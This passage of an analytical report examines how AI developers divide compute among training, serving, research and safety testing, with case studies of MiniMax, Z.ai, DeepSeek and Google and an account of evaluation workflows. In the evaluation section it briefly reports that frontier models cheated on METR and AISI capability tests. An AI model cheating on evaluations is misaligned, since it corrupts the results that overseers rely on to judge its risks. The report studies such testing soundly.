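Final runs took less than a quarter of the money at all three companies, although OpenAI's budget was more than 20 times either of the others'. How the companies rank by that share is less certain, because one video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40 percent of MiniMax's estimated spending on final runs, and Denain and Wu could only narrow its cost to between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2 percent, with a range of 6.4 to 23.5 percent. That figure is somewhat too low, because the total still includes research on Hailuo.

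Denain and Wu's $141 million total for MiniMax also doesn't match the twelve months they say they used. MiniMax reports training costs of $140.6 million for 2024, including $103.1 million in the first nine months, and $142.4 million for the first nine months of 2025. Costs from October 2024 through September 2025 therefore add up to about $180 million, and the $141 million looks like the figure for calendar 2024. If they divided by $141 million, the share spent on final runs should be about 18 percent, not 22.6 percent. But they may have used the right total and printed the wrong one. Their median estimate for Hailuo 02 is $18 million. If that is 40 percent of spending on final runs, that spending is about $45 million, which is closer to 22.6 percent of $180 million (about $41 million) than of $141 million (about $32 million).

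Z.ai's total of $216 million is probably too low. A separate breakdown by Epoch AI puts the company's R&D compute at $183 million for the first half of 2025, which would leave only $33 million for the second half of 2024. The total also covers only fees paid to outside computing providers, and Z.ai has some equipment of its own. A higher total would bring the share for final runs below 12.3 percent.

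These are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations, because they keep chips busier than experiments do. For example, if MiniMax's final runs reached 30 percent utilisation and everything else reached 15 percent, final runs would have done about 37 percent of the operations for 22.6 percent of the money.

### Research and serving

Both companies spent far more on research than on serving users. The table combines figures from MiniMax with Epoch AI's reading of the two companies' listing documents.

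| Company and period | R&D compute | Serving | R&D per dollar of serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, 2023 | $47 million | $4 million | $11.50 |
| MiniMax, 2024 | $141 million | $26 million | $5.40 |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | $3.70 |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | $20 |

Neither company was close to the even split that Epoch AI's formula would suggest, though MiniMax was moving towards it. Z.ai spent very little on serving because most of its revenue came from customers who installed its models on their own servers. Only 15 percent came from its online platform in the first half of 2025.

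A year later, that share was 86.5 percent. Z.ai's cost of revenue, which includes serving, had risen more than sevenfold, while its R&D expenses had grown by a third. MiniMax's R&D expenses, including staff, rose 139 percent to $297 million in the first half of 2026, according to Caixin Global's *MiniMax's Revenue Jumps 280% as Business Customers Drive Growth* (2026).

### Do chips stand idle between training runs?

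The spending figures make it unlikely that the end of a big training run frees most of a company's research chips for testing until the next run is ready. With a fleet of constant size, 22.6 percent of a year's spending would pay for the whole fleet for about 82 days, and 12.3 percent for about 45 days. A company that left its chips idle for the rest of the year would waste most of its research budget.

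Shorter idle periods might not show up in the figures, because a rented chip usually costs the same whether or not it is working. But companies can use that time for experiments, data generation and trial runs for the next model. MiniMax's training bill covers architectural experiments and early prototypes, and the company told investors that it keeps utilisation high by moving computing resources between jobs as needed.

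Z.ai's release schedule leaves little time between projects. It released six versions of its main model, from GLM-4.6 to GLM-5.3, in about 11 months. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by scaling up post-training for one month, keeping the same architecture and size as GLM-5.2. It released GLM-5.3-Flash, which has a new architecture and needed its own pretraining, in the same month as GLM-5.3. The two projects almost certainly overlapped, so chips that finished work on one could move to the other.

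In theory, companies that trail the leaders need fewer experiments because they can copy what already works. MiniMax's higher share for final runs fits this idea, as does Anthropic's allegation that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu don't think three companies are enough to settle whether this is true. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that both Chinese companies still spend much more on experiments than on final runs.

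Customer demand competes for the same chips. Mo and Chen reported for Reuters in March 2026 that Z.ai had raised the price of access to its models by 83 percent in the first quarter, while requests grew by 400 percent. In June, Caixin Global's *Zhipu Seeks $2.2 Billion Shanghai Listing to Fuel AI Expansion* (2026) attributed recent price rises at Z.ai and MiniMax to strong demand and limited computing capacity. In its results for the first half of 2026, MiniMax describes efficient inference as a way to do more post-training, experiments and deployment.

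### Why a free chip is not a free week

Even if a training run does free up chips, it may do so too early for testers. Pretraining often uses the most chips at once, but when it ends, the model still has to go through post-training, so testers don't yet have a near-final checkpoint. GLM-5.3's extra post-training alone took a month, and in that time a company will usually have moved the pretraining chips to another project.

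Testers also need time before a release, and spare chips don't guarantee it. A company can release a model the next day because a competitor is about to launch, even if half its cluster is idle. It can also keep testing for six weeks while using nearly all its research chips to develop the next model, if it sets some aside for the testers.

Idle chips could still create pressure to release a model sooner. Suppose a company rents 100,000 accelerators to serve a new model, at $2 an hour each. The rent is $4.8 million a day, so if the chips sit idle during three weeks of testing, the company would waste about $100 million. Z.ai reports running its models on more than 100,000 Chinese-made chips, so a cluster of this size is realistic, though those chips may cost less than $2 an hour.

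But the company owes the $4.8 million whether or not it releases the model. Waiting costs it the difference in value between what the chips would do after the launch and what they can do in the meantime. Suppose serving the new model is worth the $2 an hour the company pays. If the chips can run experiments that are also worth $2 an hour until the launch, waiting costs nothing. If the experiments are worth $1.80 an hour, waiting costs $480,000 a day, or about $10 million over three weeks.

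The full $4.8 million a day is therefore a reason to hurry only if the company has no experiments that could run on the chips and no older model that customers still want. Z.ai's Chinese-made chips may come closest to having no other use, because the company uses them mainly for inference and their limited memory makes some work difficult. GLM-5.3-Flash was the first model that Z.ai served under very heavy traffic entirely from a cluster of such chips. Yet demand was growing so quickly that Z.ai could probably have used many of the chips for its older models, if it had adapted those models to the hardware.

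Even with every chip busy, a company would lose money by waiting if it expected the new model to earn much more than $2 per chip-hour.

### What the companies disclose about testing

The financial accounts contain little information about safety testing. MiniMax includes "large-scale evaluation" in its cloud bill for training. That may include some safety tests, but the company's breakdown of R&D costs doesn't separate evaluation from training, or safety tests from tests of ability.

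Before releasing GLM-5.3-Flash, Z.ai put it on two public platforms, OpenRouter and OpenCode, under the name Ox-Alpha, without saying who had made it. Z.ai says it became the most used model on both within a week and processed more than 62 trillion tokens in six days. The company calls this "real-world invocation testing" but does not report any search for dangerous behaviour. Since the public could use the model as soon as Ox-Alpha went online, any safety testing meant to come before public use had to be finished by then, not by the official launch.

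Z.ai also reports high scores on CyberGym and ExploitGym, which test how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. It presents them as evidence that it can sell cybersecurity services, but safety testers would also want these results before a release. Neither the scores nor the account of Ox-Alpha shows how many days or chips Z.ai gave to safety testing. Early testing is especially important for both companies because, as Denain and Wu note, they have published most of their models. A developer can't take back downloaded copies if a later test finds a fault.

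## How DeepSeek moves servers between users and research

MiniMax told investors that it moves computing between jobs as needed, but gave no numbers. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open models, published some in *Day 6*, which covers the 24 hours from noon on 27 February 2025, Beijing time. The company was then serving its general-purpose model V3 and its reasoning model R1. Demand was high by day and low at night, so DeepSeek used all of its servers for users at peak daytime hours and moved some of them to research and training at night.

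### What one day's figures imply

Each server had eight Nvidia H800 chips. The number of servers answering users peaked at 278 and averaged 226.75. On average, about 51 servers (410 chips), or 18 percent of the peak, were free for other work.

Most of that capacity came at night. If DeepSeek had released servers for only eight hours, it would have had about 154 servers, or 1,230 chips, for research during those hours and none for the rest of the day. It may also have had other chips available for research all day. *Day 6* refers to "all nodes", but *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024) describes an older DeepSeek cluster with 10,000 Nvidia A100s, so the phrase probably means all the H800 servers available for V3 and R1.

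410 chips provide 9,840 chip-hours a day. That is enough for about 34 of the small trial runs Hugging Face did for SmolLM3, or one of the four versions of Olmo 3's first post-training stage. Pretraining the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 would take more than three months at that rate.

Tokens are a more useful measure for testing. DeepSeek's servers processed 608 billion input tokens that day and generated 168 billion output tokens. At the same rate, the spare servers could have generated about 38 billion output tokens, enough for 3.8 million test conversations a day if each takes 10,000. Few sets of test questions are that large, though tests in which the model works on a task for hours can use far more tokens each.

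The figures also show why users come first during the day. At R1's prices, the day's tokens would have brought in $562,027, or about $13 per chip-hour, while DeepSeek put the cost of renting a chip at $2 an hour. Headlines such as ThePrint's *China’s DeepSeek claims theoretical cost-profit ratio of 545% per day* came from this comparison. The real revenue was much lower, because V3 was cheaper than R1 and the app and website were free, but even a quarter of $13 would more than cover the hourly rental cost. A chip with no users to serve at 4 a.m. earns nothing, so using it for any useful experiment is a gain.

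### How a server changes jobs

*Day 6* does not explain how DeepSeek switches servers between serving users and research. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* describes how the company's scheduling software, HAI Platform, interrupted and restarted jobs on the older cluster, and the same steps would work for switching these servers.

Suppose a researcher has queued an experiment that needs four servers. In the evening, DeepSeek stops sending new user requests to some of its servers and lets them finish the ones they have. The scheduler then looks for a queued job that fits the free servers. It labels servers by hardware type and network area, so it can give the experiment four similar servers with fast connections between them. The experiment then runs through the night.

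In the morning, the scheduler sends the experiment an interruption signal. The experiment saves a checkpoint, notifies the cluster that it is ready to stop and releases its servers, which reload the model that serves users. When servers are next free, the experiment resumes from the checkpoint.

A checkpoint used this way has to hold both the model's parameters and the state of the optimiser, the part of the training software that calculates how to adjust those parameters. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* reports that DeepSeek's software typically saved a checkpoint every five minutes, and that saving or loading one took a few seconds. A planned interruption therefore loses very little work, and a hardware failure loses at most about five minutes of it.

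Pre-emption means stopping one job to give its chips to a more important one. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a later DeepSeek model, describes a cluster-wide scheduler under which "any running task may be preempted at any time". DeepSeek thus still relied on this approach more than a year after the figures in *Day 6*.

### Why a large training run does not fit

In a large training run, each chip handles part of the model or part of the data, and the chips have to combine their results at every step, so if one server drops out, the others wait. *DeepSeek Open Infra* (Srivathsun, 2025) reports that DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips, so the average spare capacity was a fifth of what that run used.

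A team can restart a run on fewer chips, but each step takes longer. In a test on the A100 cluster, a training step for a 16-billion-parameter model took 6.5 seconds on 640 chips and 79.6 seconds on 40. A run that got its chips only at night would also be paused for most of the day.

Like training, serving a large model needs many closely connected chips. *Scaling Up Throughput-oriented LLM Inference Applications on Heterogeneous Opportunistic GPU Clusters* (2025) notes that clusters give both the highest priority for this reason, so a few huge jobs take up most of the chips. Smaller jobs, such as batch tests, have to use whatever capacity is left.

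Companies also keep spare serving capacity for sudden peaks in demand. In *ROSE*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked at a day of requests to Microsoft's AI services. The busiest minute had 1.7 times the average traffic, and the busiest second of one five-minute stretch had 4.2 times that stretch's average. Companies can't move servers fast enough to follow changes like these, so they have to keep more servers ready than they usually need. DeepSeek's average of 227 servers assigned to users probably includes some that were waiting for requests.

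### Which chips can move

DeepSeek could move servers more easily because it used the same type of chip for training and serving. Other companies have less freedom to do this if some of their chips, such as OpenAI's Jalapeño, mainly suit inference. Anthropic rents several kinds of chip and has built a system to route work among them.

The network matters as much as the chip when a company moves servers from serving users to training. DeepSeek uses some servers to read users' text, in groups of four, and others to write the answers, in groups of 18. If it releases whole groups, 51 servers are roughly two writing groups and three reading groups. The servers in a group exchange data constantly, so they already have the fast connections that a training job needs. A company that served a small model on poorly connected machines could not train a big model on them.

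Many companies also keep their training and serving chips in separate data centres. Gao and colleagues, at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Alibaba, say the links between such sites carry 10 to 200 gigabits per second. They took up to 145 seconds to copy a model from one cluster to another, even over a link faster than those between most data centres. That delay is a problem for reinforcement learning, which needs an update at every step. Distance matters much less for a safety test, which uses a fixed checkpoint that the company can copy once.

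### Which jobs suit leftover capacity

| Job | Chips needed at once | Effect of an interruption | Fit with spare capacity at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of a checkpoint | Enough to run one copy of the model | Unfinished answers wait | Good |
| Generating training data | Enough to run one copy of the model | Unfinished answers wait | Good |
| Small experiments | Often a single server | The run continues from its last checkpoint | Good |
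| Reinforcement-learning attempts | Flexible | The next training step may have to wait | Fair |
| Pretraining a large model | Hundreds or thousands | The whole run stops | Poor |
| Testing by people | Enough to run one copy of the model | The tester has to wait | Poor, unless testers work at night |

Testing by people is hard to fit around user demand, because experts who try to get dangerous answers out of a model mostly work during the day, when users need the most servers. A company with testers on several continents could spread the work over the night hours.

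*DeepSeek-V4* warns that discarding interrupted answers and starting them again biases the results toward short answers, which are more likely to finish before an interruption. The paper is concerned with training, where the model would learn to write shorter answers, but the same bias could distort automated safety tests.

Suppose interruptions come at random, once an hour on average, and half of a model's attempts at a task take six minutes while the other half take an hour. About 90 percent of the short attempts would finish without interruption, but only 37 percent of the long ones. If the testers replaced each interrupted attempt with a new one, long attempts would make up 29 percent of the final sample instead of 50 percent. If the model behaves badly mainly in long attempts, the testers would underestimate how often it does so.

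DeepSeek avoids the problem by recording each token as the model writes it. When the scheduler interrupts an answer, the software also saves the model's working memory of the text so far, and the model later resumes from the same point. If a hardware fault destroys the working memory, the model can rebuild it from the recorded tokens.

DeepSeek does something similar for sandboxes, the isolated computers in which a model runs programs during training and evaluation. It logs every command and its result. When an interrupted task resumes, the system replays the recorded results so that it doesn't repeat a command that should run only once.

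### Sharing chips from second to second

DeepSeek's daily handover leaves a lot of capacity unused, because serving chips also have short lulls during the day. Two systems papers from 2026 describe attempts to use those lulls.

When Gao and colleagues replayed a day of real traffic on eight H800s, the chips used on average 19 percent of their computing units and 14 percent of their memory. *ROSE* uses the spare capacity for reinforcement-learning attempts by keeping the serving model and the model in training on the same chips. When users send more requests, the software takes memory back from the model in training and delays its work until replies to users are fast enough again.

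The tests used two Qwen3 models, with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters. The smaller model had 16 chips of its own and could borrow up to 16 serving chips. The larger had 48 and could borrow up to 64. Training throughput was 1.3 to 3.3 times that of systems limited to their own chips, and replies to users stayed within the target times.

Most of this gain comes from having more chips, because Gao and colleagues compared systems with different numbers of them. A company with idle serving chips would still benefit. The comparison with systems that also used temporary extra chips is a fairer test of the design, and in that comparison *ROSE* cut the time spent on attempts by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5.

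They also tried switching whole chips back and forth, which is closer to what DeepSeek does each night. With the smaller model, 1 percent of users then waited at least 1.17 seconds for a reply to begin, against a target of half a second. Switching whole servers works for the gradual change between day and night but is too slow for bursts of traffic.

*ModelLess* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, built at the Chinese payments company Ant Group, that makes whole-chip switching faster. It moves an idle model from the chips into the server's ordinary memory so that another model can use the chips for batch work. Bringing a large model back takes about four seconds, compared with more than four minutes for a fresh start.

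They studied a week of traffic on 1,100 Nvidia H20s that served less popular models. If a model gave up its chips after a minute without requests, about 38 percent of chip time would be available to lend. If starting a model from scratch took four minutes, less than 8 percent would be available, even with the idle time before release tuned for each model. Both figures are upper limits because they assume other work is always available and ignore some difficulties of fitting it onto particular servers.

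Half of the idle periods lasted about a minute or less, but 59 percent of the idle time was in periods longer than an hour. A typical chip had to go back to its owner about 99 times a day. Borrowed chips would therefore provide plenty of time for tests, as long as the tests could run despite frequent interruptions.

Shi and colleagues found that, on one server with eight chips, the borrowing model produced 22 percent more tokens when the system paused interrupted requests instead of restarting them. They ran each method once, for four hours, and have not yet tested the complete system on reinforcement learning.

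Ant Group had about 3,000 more H20 chips running models that received no real requests. It kept those models ready in case it had to go back to an older version or test one later. A company can be short of chips for some jobs while many of its other chips sit idle.

### Whether tests get the spare hours

If a test has high enough priority, a scheduler like DeepSeek's can interrupt less important jobs and give it their chips within minutes, and those jobs lose almost no work. Without checkpoints and pre-emption, testers might have to wait days for another job to finish.

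But DeepSeek designed the scheduler to keep its chips busy. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* reports 99 percent utilisation on the older cluster, presumably meaning the share of chips assigned a job, not the share of peak speed. In a cluster this busy, a test can only get chips that another job would have used, so the test's priority matters more than the number of servers released each night. A set of tests that needs 10,000 chip-hours would take about a day with all of DeepSeek's average spare capacity and ten days with a tenth of it.

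As with the chips that OpenAI freed from Astra, the spare hours will therefore mostly go to other work unless a company reserves some for testers. However, if a company can reassign chips this easily, a lack of them is a weak excuse for cutting a test short, because it could have interrupted an experiment instead.

Paying customers may also use more of the spare hours. On 17 August 2026, DeepSeek introduced higher prices for developers from 9 a.m. to noon and from 2 to 6 p.m. Beijing time, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek to introduce peak and off-peak pricing for its API* (2026). In *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*, Rai (2026) reported for Fortune that the peak price of a million tokens rose from $0.28 to $1.32, and that tokens cost half as much at other times.

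When a customer moves a job from the afternoon to the night, research loses server time at night but gains the same amount in the afternoon, so the total number of chip-hours left for research does not fall. This could help testers who work by day. The total shrinks only if DeepSeek serves more requests overall, for example by running jobs at night that it had no room for in the afternoon.

By November, DeepSeek seemed to have little spare computing capacity. Users complained of tighter daily limits on the free app and website, and some reached theirs in less than two hours, according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power* (2026). The 51 spare servers of February 2025 are therefore a poor guide to what DeepSeek's researchers and testers have now.

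None of this shows how DeepSeek tests its models for safety. *Day 6* says the night-time servers are used for research and training and doesn't mention tests. The evaluation sections listed in the contents of *DeepSeek V4* cover standard benchmarks and practical work such as Chinese writing, search and coding, and none of their titles mentions safety. DeepSeek may have run safety tests as part of "research", but its account of the servers doesn't indicate how many chips or days any such tests used.

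A shortage of capacity left gaps in DeepSeek's comparisons with other companies' models. DeepSeek left out some scores for Z.ai's GLM-5.1 and another Chinese model, K2.6, because their services were too busy to respond. It also skipped GPT-5.4 in its tests on very long texts, after OpenAI's service failed to respond to many requests. These tests measured ability, but outside safety testers who rely on a company's public service could have the same problem.

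## How Google shares its chips among its AI lab, products and cloud customers

Google's AI lab, Google DeepMind, competes for chips with other parts of its parent company, Alphabet, such as Search and YouTube. It also competes with outside customers who rent chips from Google's cloud business, including Anthropic, one of DeepMind's main rivals. DeepSeek's servers, by comparison, switch between two jobs, handling users' requests and running the company's own research. Google designs its own TPUs and also buys Nvidia GPUs, so Alphabet's managers decide how many chips to get and who may use them.

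### Who gets chips first

Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, said in Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026) that the company first decides how much to invest in total, then divides the money among its businesses according to what each investment is likely to return, in the near term and later. It keeps reviewing the split during the year. Alphabet spent $91.4 billion on capital investment in 2025 and raised its 2026 forecast from $175–185 billion in February to $195–205 billion in July. About 60 percent of its infrastructure spending goes to servers.

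Returns are easier to estimate for Cloud, which has paying customers, than for a research laboratory. In other published remarks, Alphabet describes Gemini and the frontier models as a "foundational layer" that supports the whole company, including the businesses whose returns it compares. On Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), an analyst asked Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, how he divides scarce capacity. Pichai said he starts with what DeepMind needs to develop and train frontier models, then turns to long-range plans for Search, YouTube and Cloud. He gave the same order on the July earnings call, according to AllMind's transcript. Within Cloud, he said, serving Google's own models has priority.

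This order reduces Cloud's revenue, which Pichai said in April would have been higher if Google had been able to meet demand. But he had a reason to stress DeepMind's priority to investors who were worried about Gemini falling behind. He also gave no figure for what DeepMind "needs", and its researchers may well want more than he thinks they need.

Pichai seems to make the biggest decisions himself. On the April call, an analyst cited a podcast in which Pichai described being acutely short of compute and checking almost every week that Google was deploying it correctly. That is fairly good evidence of his involvement, but he has not explained on these calls what happens when DeepMind and Cloud want the same chips. His answers about allocation also did not mention safety testing. If Google counts testing as part of frontier development, it should come under the first priority, though it would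 still have to compete with training inside DeepMind.

Contracts with cloud customers limit how much Pichai can change the allocation of chips. Google Cloud had an order backlog of $514 billion in July, and Google expected just over half of it to become revenue within two years. Some of these orders are for TPUs that Google will install in customers' own data centres, but most are ordinary cloud contracts. Google can't easily take back chips it has promised to a customer, so DeepMind's priority probably matters most when new capacity arrives. Pichai said in February that closing this year's gap depended on what the company had done in earlier years.

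Google began renting chips from other companies to get through the shortage. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported a deal for GPUs from SpaceX, which owns another of DeepMind's rivals, and a plan to use more outside capacity in the third quarter. Pichai said a six-month rental could be worth its high cost if it kept a very large Cloud customer until Google had its own chips to offer. *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that by the third quarter, capital spending had reached a record $51.4 billion and free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion.

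### Why "half to Cloud" does not mean half to outsiders

Around half of Alphabet's machine-learning compute went to Cloud in 2025, and Ashkenazi expected just over half in 2026. Cloud's share includes some of the compute used to run DeepMind's Gemini, because Cloud also sells access to the model. When a business uses Gemini through Google Cloud, the chips that process its requests count as Cloud's.

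Epoch AI therefore estimates DeepMind's share of each half separately and includes the inference for its models. Applying its central estimates to the 3.42 million H100-equivalents that Google probably had running at the end of 2025 gives this rough division:

| Use | H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud: business use of Gemini | 0.60 million | 17.5% |
| Cloud: rentals and other companies' models | 1.11 million | 32.5% |
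| Internal: DeepMind research and consumer use of Gemini | 0.97 million | 28.5% |
| Internal: advertising, recommendations and other uses | 0.74 million | 21.5% |

DeepMind's two rows add up to 46 percent, or nearly 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's 90 percent range is wide, from 1.0 to 2.55 million, because both the size of the fleet and DeepMind's share of it are uncertain. The fleet could be from 2.6 to 4.6 million, since Epoch AI has to estimate how many chips Google owned and how many it had installed. Even if the fleet were known to be exactly 3.42 million, the range would be about 1.1 to 2.3 million, because DeepMind's share could be from 32 to 67 percent.

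The evidence on DeepMind's share of Google's compute is mixed. Alphabet reported $16.8 billion of costs in 2025 for "Alphabet-level activities", mostly shared AI research. That is close to OpenAI's total R&D spending of $19 billion, and Google's compute is cheaper, perhaps under $1 an hour for each H100-equivalent. If half of the money went on compute, DeepMind would have had more than a million H100-equivalents for research alone, which Epoch AI thinks is perhaps too many. The industry analysts SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training used roughly 40 percent of all Google's compute. But Google's advertising business is about as big as Meta's, and recommendation systems use a large part of Meta's chips, which suggests a smaller share for DeepMind.

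Pichai's July remarks suggest that DeepMind has a larger share of Google's chips than Epoch AI's central estimate. He said that even for most Cloud customers, Google was using its TPUs and GPUs "mainly for serving our models". If that means more than half of Cloud's chips, DeepMind's share of Cloud is well above the 35 percent that Epoch AI assumed for 2025. If DeepMind had 60 percent of Cloud's chips and its share of the internal half were unchanged, it would have nearly 59 percent of the total. But Pichai was speaking half a year later, and he may have been counting customers rather than chips. A few very large rentals could then still take most of Cloud's chips.

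None of these figures separates the computing DeepMind uses for research from what it uses to serve its models, and safety testing is a small part of either. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind had 420,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, so its supply nearly quadrupled over the next year, when Google's safety documentation drew its strongest criticism.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the "experimental" label

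That criticism concerned Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released in stages.

| Date in 2025 | Release | Safety documentation |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | "Experimental" version for developers and paying subscribers; free users got it within a week | None |
| 4 April | Paid preview for developers | None |
| Mid-April | No new version | A short model card |
| 5 June | Updated preview | No full report yet |
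| 17 June | General release of the 5 June version | Full technical report |

Google published the model card, which describes the model and summarises its test results, about three weeks after the public could first use the model. The full report came 12 weeks after the first release. In it, Google disclosed that the model had passed an early-warning threshold for helping with cyberattacks but had not reached the level that Google's safety framework treats as critical.

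In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI. They accused Google of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments by publishing the model card weeks late, with little about outside testing. Google had signed the commitments at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, promising to assess risks before deployment, to be open about how it did so, and to explain what part governments and other outsiders played.

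Google's main defence had come in early April, when Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product team, said that an experimental release was a limited way to gather feedback before a full launch and that the model card would come with general availability. She added that Google had already tested the model for safety, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour. After the letter, the company said it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK government's AI Security Institute, had examined the model. But it acknowledged that the institute had received the model only after the March release.

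Google's distinction would make sense for a trial with a few hundred developers who know what they are using, but it makes much less sense for a model that anyone can use for free. The label "experimental" doesn't deter people who want help with a cyberattack or make the model's answers any safer.

The label also makes it hard to measure how long testers had before release. If the release date is 17 June, testers had the final version for at least 12 days beforehand, but the public had it for those 12 days too. If it is 25 March, the government testers started only after release. The March date is better for judging safety because that is when outsiders could first do harm with the model. Google has not said when its own testers received a near-final checkpoint of the March version, so it is unknown how long they had to test it before release.

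### Gemini 3 and Gemini 4

Google released its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, in November 2025 as a "preview", which also stops short of general availability. This time it published a model card and a separate report on its safety framework within days, and said it had given the UK AI Security Institute early access. Google could therefore document a model at launch without waiting for general availability, which weakens its argument about 2.5 Pro.

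Gemini 4, which Google has since released, was still in training in July 2026, when one analyst asked Pichai how Google could speed up its releases to match other laboratories and another pressed him on whether Gemini could stay at the frontier. Pichai said that competing at the frontier would take a much larger base model, and that Google was putting a lot of its compute and effort into building one. He also planned to release models "almost at a monthly cadence" while that work continued.

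Google already releases its smaller Flash models at the faster pace. Pichai said that Gemini 3.6 Flash arrived six weeks after 3.5 Flash. He may have been counting from a later stage of 3.5 Flash's release, because Google announced that model at its I/O conference, which opened on 19 May, about nine weeks before the July call. If Google released a new version every month, a three-week testing window would take up most of the time between releases. Google could keep such a window by testing each version while it trains the next, but it would need enough testers and chips for both. If testers then found a serious problem, the next version might already contain it.

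### Does a shortage of chips explain the record?

Google was short of chips throughout this period, so the shortage alone can't explain why the documentation improved between March and November 2025. Alphabet's leaders still described supply as tight when they discussed the November model the following February, and Pichai expected it to stay tight all year. DeepMind had far more chips by November, which may have helped it finish tests sooner. But Google had also faced months of public criticism by then, so either the extra chips or the criticism could explain the improvement.

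The late model card is especially hard to blame on a lack of chips. Google says it had already run its own safety tests before the March release, so only the document was missing. Writing one takes staff time and management approval but hardly any computing.

Outside testing usually uses few chips compared with public use. By April 2026, developers were putting more than 16 billion tokens a minute through Google's models. A test set of 100,000 conversations with 10,000 tokens each comes to a billion tokens, or about four seconds of that traffic. Long tests of agents would take more, and developers' traffic was lower in early 2025. Google's total also includes small models and the text that users send, both of which take less computing to process. Even so, a company that could offer 2.5 Pro to free users within a week could have spared enough capacity for a government institute to test it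 beforehand.

A chip shortage might have encouraged the staged release in another way, because strict usage limits on an experimental version let a company release a model to the public before it has enough chips for a full launch. Without that option, Google might have had to wait, which would have given testers more time. The quick extension to free users suggests that capacity was not a tight limit in this case, but Google has not published how many chips it had ready for 2.5 Pro or why it chose 25 March.

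Google is also unlikely to have hurried to launch to avoid idle chips, because Cloud customers were waiting for any spare capacity. The bigger risk of delaying was that a competitor would launch first.

Competition and Google's own release policy therefore explain the 2.5 Pro record better than a lack of chips does. The public evidence can't separate these two causes, because releasing "experimental" models before documenting them is itself a way to compete. It is harder to rule out chip capacity as a cause of the faster schedule in 2026. Extra chips let Google train more versions at once, and analysts raised the SpaceX rental and the pace of releases in the same question. Pichai talked about the schedule and Gemini 4 in his answer, but did not say whether rented chips would speed up either.

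## What safety testing needs in chips and time

An outside test of Gemini 2.5 Pro would have needed very little computing compared with Google's ordinary traffic, but a safety test also takes people and time. In most tests for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, testers give a model a set of tasks and count how many it completes. They run each task several times because a model that fails once may succeed on the next try.

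### The steps of an evaluation

| Step | What it mostly needs | When it can start |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing tasks | Experts | Before the model exists |
| Getting the model's best performance | Engineers, and chips for trial runs | When a checkpoint arrives |
| Running the attempts | Chips | When the set-up works |
| Grading | Software or a second model, sometimes experts | As each attempt ends |
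| Reading transcripts | People, with help from AI | As each attempt ends |
| Fixing problems and retesting | Engineers, then chips again | When testers find a problem |

Good tasks take a lot of expert time. METR's RE-Bench compares models with people on seven research-engineering problems. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on Hugging Face's site, counts 71 attempts by human experts on these problems, each of which has an eight-hour limit.

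Tasks also become too easy as models improve. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the newest models completed nearly all of the longest tasks in its suite of narrow cyber tests, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Without the limit, they succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate how long a task they could handle. More chips won't help testers who discover only when the checkpoint arrives that their tasks are too easy.

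Before the main run, testers must work out how to get a model's best performance, which they call elicitation. They adjust the prompts and the scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and keep track of long work. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how much such choices matter in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, using Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Letting models submit further answers raised their success rate by 25 percentage points if the software showed them whether each answer was right, and by 9 points if it didn't.

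Even a carefully prepared test can give a misleading score until someone reads the transcripts, the records of what the model did in each attempt. In June 2026 METR tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model can complete at a given success rate. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted attempts in which the model cheated as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures reliable. A month later, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

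If a test produces 5,000 transcripts and a person needs half an hour to check each one, ten people would need more than six weeks to check them all. If an AI system picks out the 200 most suspicious, the same people can finish in 10 hours, though they will miss any problems in the transcripts it didn't pick out. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning that caught many cases of cheating.

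If a tool broke during the test, engineers repair it and repeat the affected attempts. If the model itself is at fault, the company has to retrain it or add a safeguard, then test the new version, including on tasks that the old version passed. This second round of testing can't start until the new version is ready, even if chips are free.

### How long the attempts take

Suppose testers give a model 500 tasks, with 10 attempts at each and 1 million tokens per attempt, for a total of 5 billion tokens. If each of 100 chips generates 1,000 tokens a second, the job takes 50,000 seconds, or about 14 hours, and costs less than $3,000 at $2 per chip-hour. The assumed speed is realistic, since DeepSeek's servers averaged about 1,070 output tokens a second per chip in February 2025.

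A single attempt has its own speed limit, because a model writes one token after another. At 50 tokens a second, a million tokens take 5.6 hours, no matter how many chips the testers have. The time for the whole test is therefore at least the larger of two numbers:

N × L ÷ (C × r)  and  L ÷ v

Here N is the number of attempts, L the number of tokens in each, C the number of chips, r the speed of a chip and v the speed of one attempt. The two numbers are equal when C = N × v ÷ r, which is 250 chips in this example. Up to that point, doubling the chips halves the time. Beyond it, extra chips don't reduce the time further. L isn't in the formula, so the useful number of chips depends on the number of attempts but not on their length.

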